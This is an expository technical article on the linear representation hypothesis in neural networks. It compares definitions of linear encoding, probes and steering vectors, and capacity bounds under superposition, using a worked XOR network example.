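# Linear representations of concepts in neural networks, and how the choice of representation map changes the result

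## What it means to say that a network encodes a concept linearly

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance, so researchers have to work out afterwards which numbers, or combinations of them, track a recognisable concept, such as the sentiment of a film review or the presence of a dog in a picture. A network encodes a concept *linearly* if multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results gives the concept's value. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks commonly encode concepts this way. Much practical work relies on it, including methods for detecting concepts inside language models and for changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal numbers. Whether the claim holds for a given concept depends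 on which numbers the researcher uses, and on a few other decisions that are easy to leave unstated.

### Layers, activations and parameters

A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to produce its activation. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), perhaps the most common such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The penultimate layer is the last vector of activations before the network's final linear map to its outputs.

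The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them using gradients. A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each parameter, and each derivative is the rate at which the output, or a measure of error (the loss), changes as that parameter changes.

Large language models mostly use the transformer architecture, which handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In their draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the transformer in terms of a residual stream, which is a running vector for each token. Every component of the network takes that vector as input and adds its output back into it. The components are grouped into blocks, and after the last block a matrix converts the vector into scores for the possible next tokens. A model may have from 12 to 96 or more blocks, so "the activations" of a transformer could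 mean the residual stream at any of dozens of depths, the units inside one block, or all of these together.

The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so (1, −2)·(2, 1) = 2 − 2 = 0. An inner product of zero means that the vectors are orthogonal, i.e. at right angles. The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of its inner product with itself, so the norm of (1, −2) is √5, about 2.24.

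With these in hand the claim can take an exact form. The *representation map*, written φ, is the function that turns an input x into the vector of internal numbers under study. The *target function* g turns the same input into the value of the concept, say 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. A *linear probe* is a weight vector w whose inner product with φ(x) should come out at g(x). Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gives a strict version: a network linearly represents a set of target functions if each g in the set has some w, no longer than a fixed bound τ, such that

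w·φ(x) = g(x) for every input x.

The bound prevents arbitrarily large weights from being used to satisfy the equation. Boix-Adserà takes φ to be the concatenated activations of all the internal units, and notes that the penultimate layer, or the gradient of the network with respect to its parameters, would also be a reasonable choice. Experimenters usually relax the definition by allowing the probe a constant term and accepting a small error on a sample of inputs instead of requiring equality on all inputs.

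### A network small enough to check by hand

Exclusive or (XOR) is the function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the kind then in use cannot compute it. Two layers can. A well-known solution, which Jurafsky and Martin take from the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, has two hidden units:

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

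h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | XOR = h1 − 2·h2 | AND = h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Let the representation map be the hidden vector (h1, h2). XOR is then linear, with probe vector (1, −2), and so is AND, with probe vector (0, 1). OR is also linear because it equals h1 − h2, even though nothing later in the network computes OR.

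The first input, x1, is not linear in the hidden vector. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the hidden vector (1, 0), but x1 is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. No probe, linear or non-linear, can recover x1 from the hidden vector, because any function of that vector gives the same output for both inputs.

A milder failure affects the function that equals 1 when both inputs are 0. The hidden vector is then (0, 0), and its inner product with any w is 0, so a probe without a constant term can't output 1. If the probe can add a constant, 1 − h1 + h2 computes the function.

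If the representation map instead returns the raw inputs (x1, x2), then x1 is linear, with probe vector (1, 0), but XOR is not. The input (0, 0) requires any constant term to be zero, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) then require both weights to be 1, so (1, 1) gives 2 instead of 0. The inputs contain all the information needed to compute XOR, but a weighted sum cannot extract it. The hidden layer contains less information than the inputs but makes XOR easier to extract, so a finding about linear encoding is mostly about how the information is formatted.

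No weighted sum of the raw inputs x1 and x2 equals AND, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) force both weights to zero. But a classifier can compute AND by checking whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, since x1 + x2 − 1 is above zero only for (1, 1). Researchers use "linear" both for functions that equal a weighted sum and for those that can be computed by applying a threshold to one. On the raw inputs, AND is linear only in the second sense, and XOR is linear in neither.

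### Reading a concept and writing it

A probe vector is used to read a concept's value, which is given by the vector's inner product with the activations. Researchers also want to write, or change, the concept's value by adding a vector to the activations, and they call a vector used this way a steering vector. In the XOR network, one vector does not serve both purposes.

When exactly one input is 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0). When both are, it is (2, 1). So for all four inputs

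(h1, h2) = XOR·(1, 0) + AND·(2, 1).

The vector that carries XOR into the hidden layer is therefore (1, 0), while the probe that recovers it is (1, −2), about 63 degrees away. Suppose the input is (1, 1), so the hidden vector is (2, 1), and we want to raise XOR from 0 to 1. Adding (1, 0) gives (3, 1). The XOR probe now gives 3 − 2 = 1, the AND probe still gives 1, and the network's output becomes 1 as intended. Adding the probe vector instead gives (3, −1), where XOR comes out at 5 and AND at −1. Using (1, 0) as a probe also fails, because it returns h1, the number of inputs that are on, which is 2 for the input (1, 1). Steering can also push activations to values that ordinary inputs do not produce. Even the correct edit does this here, since no input gives (3, 1), which would require XOR and AND to both be 1.

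Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, state the general rule. Suppose the activations are a sum of writing vectors a1, a2 and so on, each multiplied by the value of its concept. A probe b1 for the first concept then returns that concept's value times b1·a1, plus the second concept's value times b1·a2, and so on. To read the first concept exactly, b1·a1 must be 1 and all the other products must be 0. The writing vectors don't have to be orthogonal to each other. In the paper's example, the writing vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not orthogonal, but both values can be read exactly because each concept's probe is orthogonal to the other's writing vector.

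Garg and colleagues prove that the two vectors for one concept can be almost at right angles in layers with enough dimensions, if only a few concepts are active at a time and the readings may be slightly off. But if neither vector may be longer than 1 and the readings are nearly exact, the two must nearly coincide, and different concepts must have nearly orthogonal vectors. The picture of one concept as one direction is right under those conditions. The XOR network does not meet these conditions, because two of its four vectors are longer than 1.

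### Where the term comes from

The idea came from two largely separate lines of work, one on writing concepts into representations and one on reading them out. On the writing side, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, described networks that learn one vector for each word from large amounts of text. Subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "Queen". Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) added the example that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris". If the same difference turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman", then gender behaves like a direction along which a word can be moved.

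How often such analogies work depends heavily on which words are tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, another collection of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of them in one evaluation but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) brought attention to reading concepts from activations. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, at each layer of several image classifiers to predict the image's label from that layer's activations. They compared probes to thermometers because fitting one leaves the model unchanged. In ResNet-50, a deep network for recognising objects in photographs, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. Layers cannot add information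 about the image, so the fall in error shows that deeper layers made the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use.

Some of that fall in error may come from giving the probes more numbers at deeper layers. To keep the probes to a manageable size, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of a layer over the whole image, which left the probe with 3 numbers at the input and 2,048 at the end. Depth also seems to matter in its own right, because the error still dropped from 77% to 51% over six blocks where the count stayed at 1,024. But a good probe result does not by itself show that the network learned a useful representation through training. In their smaller experiment on handwritten digits, passing the images through the network's random, untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

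Nelson Elhage and colleagues brought reading and writing together in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and popularised the current name. Lee and colleagues state their claim as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." One argument for expecting this is that a unit begins by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick out a linearly encoded concept in one step, which it could not do if the concept were encoded nonlinearly. Garg and colleagues point out that this argument equates storing a concept along a direction with being able to read it with a weighted sum.

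Lee and colleagues trace the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper about whether people picture numbers along a line. The phrase became common in machine learning only after 2022. Their Google Scholar search found 11 new papers using it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, though these counts miss earlier work on linear structure that did not use the phrase. The hypothesis quickly became a standard assumption, and many of the papers cite it as a reason to use linear tools without testing it.

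### Four choices behind every claim

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only once the researcher has specified the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data. The model and location together determine the representation map, the feature is the target, and the data are the inputs. Boix-Adserà's definition adds a fourth choice, a limit on the weights. In the XOR network, changing any one of these four choices can change whether the claim holds.

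If the map is the raw inputs instead of the hidden vector, XOR is no longer linear, but x1 is. With the hidden vector as the map, a linear probe can't recover x1, but it can recover the sum x1 + x2 exactly, because h1 is that sum. The choice of inputs also matters. If (1, 0) never appears in the data, x1 equals h2 on the three remaining inputs, so a linear probe for x1 works perfectly until it is tested on (1, 0).

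The limit on the probe's weights can matter just as much. On the hidden vector, the only probe vector that gives XOR is (1, −2), which has a length of about 2.24. The probe vector for AND has length 1. A researcher who allows probe vectors only up to length 2 will conclude that the hidden layer linearly encodes AND but not XOR, even though the network computes XOR.

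## Theory: the definitions in use, and the gap between storing a concept and reading it

Some published definitions of linear representation describe how a network stores concepts, as a sum of vectors in its activations, while others describe how a probe reads them. The definitions also differ on whether the condition must hold for every input or only on average, and on how much error is acceptable. The choice of definition can determine whether a finding supports the linear representation hypothesis or counts against it, and it changes how many concepts a layer can hold.

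### Directions, sums and circles

*Toy Models of Superposition* backs its claim that features (the literature's usual word for concepts) are directions with a formula. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's value:

φ(x) = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + z3·a3 + …

Here z1 is the value of the first feature for the input x, and a1 is its direction. The equation defines linear storage. It covers every feature in the representation, and the equality is exact.

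Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition had combined two claims. One is that each feature is one-dimensional, so a single number along a line describes it. The other is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and that scaling up a feature's vector makes the feature more intense. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. Most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but much of it would have to start again if features did not combine by addition.

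Lee and colleagues' survey lists the days of the week as a counterexample to one-dimensional features, because some language models arrange the days in a circle. In an idealised version, the days are seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 around zero. No single direction gives the day of the week, but each day has its own direction from the centre, which a researcher could use to study that day alone. If moving outwards in that direction makes the day more intense, the circle still meets Olah's revised definition.

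Olah also considered requiring that a linear function recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was unsure whether this belonged in the definition. The requirement matters when the days of the week lie on a circle, because neighbouring days are only 51 degrees apart. A probe pointing at Tuesday returns 1 for Tuesday and 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday.

A plain sum of concept vectors also fails to capture order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, formalise the hypothesis as such a sum and point out that the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would get the same activations because they contain the same numbers. Treating "1 in second place" as a concept of its own fixes this but requires many more concepts. To avoid needing a separate vector for every pair of number and position, Zhang and McCoy build each pair's vector from one vector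 for the number and one for the position. They tested this on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced the networks' real activations with sums of these constructed vectors, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time. The activations of these networks are therefore close to a sum if the concepts are pairs of number and position, but cannot be if the concepts are numbers alone.

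### The strong and weak forms

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak form, "some or many" of the features that networks use are directions, while in the strong form "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Smith thought the evidence for the weak form was considerable but that the strong form was speculative, since finding many linear features is little evidence about whether there are other kinds.

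One of Smith's reasons for doubting the strong form is that a network may represent something tacitly, without any variable that stands for it. A chess program could move its knights correctly because many separate circuits each produce legal moves, even if no direction in its activations represents the rule. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In later comments on the essay, Smith thought "is wrong" would have fit the title better than "could be wrong". According to the comments, evidence against the strong form would be a mechanism that clearly does something useful in the network but is hard to express in terms of directions.

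Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form is the harder of the two to falsify. It claims only that some features are linear, so if someone shows that a feature is non-linear, a defender can always reply that the claim never covered that feature. They add that evidence about one feature does not carry over to another, and that new models keep replacing the ones researchers have tested.

The first argument is correct if "some" means "at least one", but then the weak form is hardly a hypothesis, because a single example proves it and examples are easy to find. The activation of any single unit is a linear function of its layer's activations, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the others, and the next layer uses it. Unless the definition of "feature" excludes such cases, the weak form cannot be false. Smith conceded something close to this, describing the well-supported version as the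 claim that more than zero things have linear representations.

Smith's original wording is more testable than the survey's paraphrase, which drops "or many" from the weak form and "or the vast majority of" from the strong one. A researcher can test "many" by listing 100 concepts in advance, setting a pass mark of, say, 50, and counting how many turn out to be linear. This is difficult because there is no agreed list of the features a network uses. The lack of a list also makes the strong form, as Smith worded it, hard to refute, because a few counterexamples such as the days of the week refute "all" but not "the vast majority". A defender of the strong form can also avoid refutation by redefining "feature", which Smith calls a common move.

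A claim about all language models remains falsifiable as new models appear, and if anything becomes easier to refute, though new models are a reason to be careful about generalising. The survey is right that a testable claim has to name its concept, mainly because "feature" has no fixed meaning, which is a problem for both forms.

### Claims about one concept, and whether the network uses it

Lee and colleagues' own definition therefore concerns one concept at a time. Besides the model, location, concept y and inputs, it fixes a loss ℓ that scores a prediction against the correct value, and a tolerance ε. The location linearly represents the concept if there are some weights W and a constant b for which

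average over inputs of ℓ(W·φ(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this means that some linear probe has an accuracy of at least 1 − ε.

Such a claim is easier to confirm than to refute. A probe that is right on 95% of the distribution proves the claim for ε = 0.05, but one that is right on only 90% does not disprove it, because a better probe may exist. This problem mostly disappears with squared error, since least squares finds the best probe directly if there is enough data.

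The condition above concerns what Lee and colleagues call representation formation, which is whether a concept has become readable by a certain point in the network. They distinguish this from representation use, which is whether the rest of the network relies on the concept to produce its output. To claim use, a researcher also has to specify an intervention (a rule for editing the activations) and show that the edit changes the output as a real change in the concept would.

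A network can form a representation of a concept without using it, as a theorem about random networks shows. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) studies networks that handle more concepts than they have dimensions by giving the concepts directions that are not exactly orthogonal (superposition). It considers a layer of ReLU units with random weights and m binary inputs, of which only a few are on at once. To read off whether inputs 1 and 2 are both on, one adds up the activations of the units whose weights for those two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the units whose weights have opposite signs. If both inputs are on, the weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the first group is more active on average. If either input is off, the two groups are equally active on average and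 the difference is close to zero.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a suitably scaled version of this probe works for every pair of inputs at once, even if the number of units grows only as a power of log m. Nobody trained the layer to compute these ANDs, and the rest of the network need not use them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain an earlier finding that probes can read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts from language models. A probe's success on a combination of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that combination.

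### How much error, and on which inputs

For binary concepts, Hänni and colleagues compare three definitions:

- A concept is *linearly separable* if some probe gives a higher reading for every input that has the concept than for any input that lacks it.
- A concept is *ε-linearly represented* if some probe, with a constant term allowed, comes within ε of the correct value (1 or 0) on every input.
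- A set of concepts is *ReLU-linearly represented* if the readings, after passing through a ReLU, have a total error below ε on average over inputs.

On the idealised circle of days, these definitions give three different results for "Tuesday". The concept is linearly separable, because the probe described above returns 1 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for other days. It is not ε-linearly represented for any ε below 0.4, because every probe misses the correct value by at least 0.4 on at least one day. But it is ReLU-linearly represented with no error. Multiplying the probe's reading by 2.66 and subtracting 1.66 gives 1 for Tuesday, 0 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative values for the other days, which the ReLU turns into 0.

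Hänni and colleagues prefer the ε-linear definition because the next layer can compute with concepts that satisfy it. If the readings for two concepts are both close to 0 or 1, a single unit can compute the AND of the concepts from the sum of the readings, as h2 does in the XOR network. Separability alone does not guarantee this. For example, each reading might lie between 0 and 1 when its concept is absent and between 1.1 and 10 when it is present. The readings for one present and one absent concept can then add up to 10, while those for two present concepts can add up to only 2.2, so no threshold on the sum picks out the inputs that have both. Hänni and colleagues prove that in some cases no layer of ReLU units can make the AND even linearly separable.

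A low average error rate can also hide frequent failures. A layer with a million outputs that gets exactly one wrong on every input has an error rate of one in a million but never produces a fully correct result. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives an extreme example, a layer with an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ that still fails on most inputs. Whether such a layer works depends on whether later computation needs every output to be correct or only most of them.

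The definitions so far compare as follows, with linear readout as Garg and colleagues define it in the last row.

| Claim | Must hold for | Error allowed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features are directions (*Toy Models of Superposition*) | Every feature | None | Features whose joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects |
| Strong form (Smith) | All features in use, or the vast majority | Not specified | One non-linear feature for "all", a count for "vast majority" |
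| Weak form (Smith) | Some features in use, or many | Not specified | Nothing for "some", a count for "many" |
| Formation (Lee and colleagues) | The average over chosen inputs | ε | Every probe has an average loss above ε |
| Linear separability (Hänni and colleagues) | Every input | Any, if the order is right | Every probe ranks some input without the concept at least as high as one with it |
| ε-linear (Hänni and colleagues) | Every input | Less than ε | Every probe is off by ε or more on some input |
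| ReLU-linear (Hänni and colleagues) | The average over inputs | Less than ε in total | Every set of probes has an average error of ε or more |
| Linear readout (Garg and colleagues) | Every combination of at most k active concepts | Less than ε | Every set of probes is off by ε or more on some combination |

Boix-Adserà's condition is stricter than any of the readout conditions here, because it demands equality on every input from a probe of limited length.

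### Storage is a claim about a whole list of concepts

A researcher can check whether one concept is readable without knowing about any others, but describing how it is stored requires a sum that accounts for the entire activation vector. In the XOR network, the hidden vector equals XOR·(1, 0) + AND·(2, 1), as given earlier, but it also equals OR·(1, 0) + AND·(1, 1) on all four inputs. The activations therefore don't determine whether the layer stores XOR and AND or stores OR and AND. The storage vector for AND is (2, 1) in the first sum and (1, 1) in the second, while its probe vector is (0, 1) in both cases.

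Editing the activations does not resolve the ambiguity here either, because adding (1, 0) raises the readings for both XOR and OR by 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that a method can reconstruct activations successfully without identifying the underlying directions.

Many concepts can also be linearly readable from a layer whose activations are not a sum of those concepts. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a model's features do not have to form a basis or dictionary for its activations, even if a projection approximately recovers each feature. The reverse question is what it takes to read concepts that a layer does store as a sum.

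### How many dimensions m concepts need

Garg and colleagues assume that a layer with d dimensions stores m concepts as an exact sum. Each concept's value lies between −1 and 1, and at most k of the values are non-zero for any input. They ask how small d can be if a decoder has to recover every value to within ε, whichever concepts are active.

If the decoder can be non-linear, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough for exact recovery, a result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. One suitable decoder picks the list of values with the smallest total absolute value among all those that would produce the observed activations, which no weighted sum can do.

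For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that d must be at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and that k²·log m is enough. Both results treat ε as fixed, and the lower bound holds only if ε is not too small. Some error is unavoidable if m is larger than d, because exact readout requires that concepts not interfere with each other, and at most d concepts can meet that requirement. So under an exact condition like Boix-Adserà's, a layer can't linearly represent more than d concepts if each can be active on its own.

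The upper bound comes from limiting interference, which is the error that other active concepts add to a reading of the first through the products b1·a2, b1·a3 and so on. Garg and colleagues choose storage vectors whose entries are randomly 1/√d or −1/√d, and use the same vectors as probes. Each vector's product with itself is exactly 1. The product of two different vectors is an average of d random signs, and the chance that it exceeds a small number μ falls exponentially as d·μ² grows. On the order of (log m)/μ² dimensions are therefore enough to keep the products of all pairs below μ. The total interference is then less than k·μ, so setting μ = ε/k keeps every reading within ε of its correct value and requires on the order of k²·(log m)/ε² dimensions.

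In the proof's formula, the number of dimensions grows much more slowly with the total number of concepts than with the number active at once. With ε = 0.5, which is enough to tell present from absent binary concepts, the formula gives about 22,700 dimensions for a million concepts with ten active. Raising the total to a billion increases this to only about 33,700, while halving the number active to five, with the total still at a million, reduces it to 5,700.

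The lower bound shows that choosing the vectors differently would not help much. The products bi·aj form an m-by-m matrix, with a row for each probe and a column for each storage vector. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 for the readings to be right. Because the vectors have d entries, the rank of the matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank m, and Noga Alon proved in 2003 that the rank stays high if the off-diagonal entries are small. If they are all below ε/k, the rank must be at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log m. In a layer with fewer dimensions than that, at least one pair of concepts must interfere by more than ε/k.

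One such pair does little harm, since a reading fails only when the total interference reaches ε. Garg and colleagues apply Alon's bound to every subset of about m/(4k) concepts to show that each contains an interfering pair. They then treat the concepts as points in a graph, with a line joining each interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a graph where every subset of a given size contains a line, and here that minimum is about 2km. This averages 2k lines for each of the m probes, so some probe has at least 2k concepts interfering with it. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction. When k such concepts are active at full strength and all others are inactive, the reading is off by more than k·(ε/k) = ε, and the readout fails.

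The next table shows how each expression grows when k doubles from 5 to 10 with a million concepts. It leaves out the constants, so only the growth between columns is meaningful.

| Decoder | Expression | k = 5 | k = 10 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, sufficient | k·log(m/k) | 61 | 115 | 1.9 times |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) | 190 | 500 | 2.6 times |
| Linear, sufficient | k²·log m | 345 | 1,382 | 4 times |

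For larger k, and m much larger still, the growth in the middle row also approaches 4.

This gap between linear and non-linear decoders depends on requiring success for every combination of k concepts, including the worst case, where all the interference terms have the same sign. If the active concepts have no special relation to the vectors, the terms mostly cancel, and k of them add up to roughly √k times the size of one instead of k times. Hoeffding's inequality, which Garg and colleagues use for pairs of vectors, then shows that about 1,500 dimensions are enough to read all million concepts to within 0.5 on 99% of inputs with ten active concepts. The number of dimensions needed only doubles when k doubles.

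Real text probably falls between the random case and the worst case. Concepts such as "cat" and "animal" tend to appear together, so active concepts are not chosen at random, but many other combinations never occur, and training need not prepare the network for them. *The Ball and the Box* similarly distinguishes reliability on inputs chosen independently of the vectors from robustness against an adversary. A capacity claim that doesn't specify which inputs must be handled could be off by a factor of about k.

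### What the theorems imply about geometry

As the "cat" and "happy" example showed, storage vectors don't have to be orthogonal to each other. They can even be close to parallel, as long as each concept's probe vector is nearly orthogonal to the *other* concepts' storage vectors.

A simplified version of Garg and colleagues' construction shows that the vectors used to store and read a concept can be nearly orthogonal without making the readings less accurate. It starts with nearly orthogonal unit vectors c1, c2 and so on, each used for both storage and readout. It then adds two dimensions, with unit vectors p and q along them. Concept i is now stored with ci + 3p and read with the probe ci + 3q. Because p and q are orthogonal to each other and to all the original vectors, every product between a probe and a storage vector is the same as before, so the readings are equally accurate. But any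 two storage vectors now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction), and so do any two probes. A concept's own storage vector and probe have a similarity of 0.1, which puts them about 84 degrees apart.

High similarity between two storage vectors therefore does not prove that the concepts interfere. The construction is also relevant to sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned vectors. Their encoder weights act as probes and their decoder weights as storage vectors, and the two often differ. Garg and colleagues note that this has caused confusion about which set contains the "true" feature vectors, and they hold that each feature has both a probe and a storage vector.

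The construction relies on long vectors, of length √10 (about 3.2) in this case. Suppose no storage or probe vector is longer than γ. An accurate reading needs bi·ai to be at least 1 − ε. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is bi·ai divided by the product of their lengths, so it must be at least (1 − ε)/γ². With a maximum length of 1 and an error of 0.01, a concept's storage and probe vectors have a similarity of at least 0.99. The probe is also nearly orthogonal to every other storage vector, so the storage vectors must be nearly orthogonal to each other, with a similarity of at most about 0.15.

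The limit on the similarity of two storage vectors rises quickly as the conditions loosen. At length 1 with an error of 0.1, it is a little over 0.5. At length 2 with the same error, it is above 1 and so rules out nothing.

### Adding an activation function, and computing further

Garg and colleagues show that the constant and activation function in each unit of the next layer give it little of the extra capacity of a non-linear decoder. They consider binary concepts and require only that a threshold on each probe's reading separate present from absent. For k below √m, the lower bound is still on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k), because enough interfering concepts can push a reading over the threshold when the concept is absent, or below it when the concept is present.

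An increasing activation function does not change the order of the readings, so applying it does not let a unit separate anything that a threshold could not already separate. In the circle of days, for example, the ReLU made Tuesday's reading exact, but a threshold could already identify Tuesday without it. The theorem covers a single unit for each concept. A two-layer decoder could combine several units to read each concept, and Garg and colleagues leave its capacity as an open question.

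Reading a concept once is also easier than computing with it through many layers, because errors build up. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that reduce the accumulated interference. If only a few concepts are active at a time, this construction lets a network of width d run deep logical circuits with about d^1.5 concepts at each step, ignoring logarithmic factors. The circuits work on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. A layer can store far more concepts for a single reading, an exponential number, although better constructions for computing with them may exist.

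Whether training produces such mechanisms is less certain. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) recounts the dispute over a small test case, in which a network with 50 units has to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rarely active inputs. Bhagat and colleagues argued that networks trained on squared error mostly exploit a term in the task that mixes the inputs, without computing in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained the network on the fourth power of the error and found that it did compute in superposition, and that a linear readout could decode its results. The fourth power penalises rare large errors much more heavily than squaring does, so the training objective comes closer to requiring a correct output for every input.

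## Theory: why the length of the weight vector is bounded

Boix-Adserà's condition limits the length of a probe's weight vector, unlike the readout conditions in the previous section's table. For each target function g, some w of length at most τ must satisfy g(x) = w·φ(x) on every input x. The same τ applies to all the target functions, and a smaller τ makes the claim stronger. Boix-Adserà considers an approximate version the more natural hypothesis. It keeps the limit on length but only requires a mean squared error of at most ε on inputs from a given distribution.

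### What a probe can do without the bound

Suppose n inputs have linearly independent representation vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then the equations w·φ(xi) = yi have a solution for any labels y1, …, yn, so some probe fits the labels perfectly, whether they record the sentiment of film reviews or the results of coin flips. Linear independence requires at least n dimensions, which is easy to reach when the map concatenates all of a network's activations and the dataset has only a thousand examples.

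The length of the solution depends on how different the representation vectors are. If two inputs have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) and the labels 0 and 1, the only exact probe is (0, 100). It fits the labels by magnifying a tiny difference, and any length limit below 100 rules it out.

Testing a probe on held-out data requires no limit on its length, and a probe fitted to coin flips will be right about half the time on new inputs. The limit is needed because the condition requires only that a suitable w exist, whether or not training would find it. In a network with 10 binary inputs and at least 1,024 activations, if the representation vectors of all 1,024 possible inputs are linearly independent, every function of the inputs has a perfect probe. There are then no further inputs to hold out, and without τ the condition would be true of every concept.

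If there are more possible inputs than φ has dimensions, the unbounded condition excludes some functions, because the functions with exact probes form a space with at most as many dimensions as φ. For a large network, this is a weak restriction.

The length can also show what training has changed. Boix-Adserà recounts a result about networks trained by gradient methods on a function of k out of d variables, where k is small. After training, the network can linearly represent any other function of the same k variables, with probes whose length depends only on k. Before training, some of those functions would have needed probes whose length grows as a power of d, with an exponent that rises with k.

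### The bound as a margin

Let g take the values 1 and −1, and let w be an exact probe for it. The boundary between the two classes is the set of points where the reading w·φ is zero. The distance from φ(x) to this boundary, called the margin, is |w·φ(x)|/‖w‖ = 1/‖w‖, which is at least 1/τ. If g takes the values 0 and 1 and the boundary is at 0.5, the margin is 1/(2‖w‖).

A margin of 0.2 is wide if the representation vectors have length 1 and narrow if they have length 1,000. *Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces* (Ben-David, Eiron and Simon, 2002) requires all points to lie within distance 1 of the origin, noting that rescaling could otherwise make the margin arbitrarily large. Dividing the margin by the representation size B, the greatest length of φ(x), has the same effect. The margin relative to B is at least 1/(τB), or 1/(2τB) for the values 0 and 1.

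In the XOR network, the hidden vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), so B is √5. The XOR probe (1, −2) also has length √5, so τB is 5. All three points lie about 0.22 from the boundary, which is a tenth of B.

### Sampling error that does not depend on dimension

A probe fitted to n random inputs may have a lower error on that sample than on all inputs. The standard way to bound this gap is to measure how well the best allowed probe could match random noise. Each input xi gets a random sign si, either 1 or −1, and the match is the average of si·(w·φ(xi)) over the sample.

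For a given set of signs, the best w of length τ points along the sum of the vectors si·φ(xi), and its match is τ/n times the length of that sum. To find the typical length, expand its square. The terms that involve two different inputs average to zero because their signs are independent. What remains is the sum of the n squared lengths ‖φ(xi)‖², which is at most nB². The average match is therefore at most

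(τ/n)·√(nB²) = τB/√n.

With τB = 5 and n = 10,000, this is 0.05. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, so the result is the same for ten activations as for ten million.

*Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) gives the resulting guarantee that the gap between sample error and true error is, on average, at most 2LτB/√n, where L is the steepest slope of the loss. For absolute error, L is 1, so the average gap here is at most 0.1. A similar guarantee based on dimension grows with √(m/n), where m is the number of dimensions. With 5,000 activations and the same 10,000 inputs, √(m/n) is 0.71, before any constants.

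The guarantee is much weaker for squared error. Readings can lie between −5 and 5, so a reading can miss a target of 0 or 1 by as much as 6. At that distance the squared error has a slope of 12, which makes the bound on the gap 1.2. That is too large to be useful, since always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of only 0.25. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take 1.44 million inputs, though the actual gap may be far smaller than the bound.

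Boix-Adserà uses this kind of argument to show that a computer can test the condition for a single target function. With high probability, the test accepts if some probe within the limit has a mean squared error of at most ε, and rejects if every such probe has an error of at least 2ε. If the smallest error is between ε and 2ε, the test may do either. The number of samples it needs grows with τ, B and 1/ε. Having more activations increases the computing time but not the number of samples needed.

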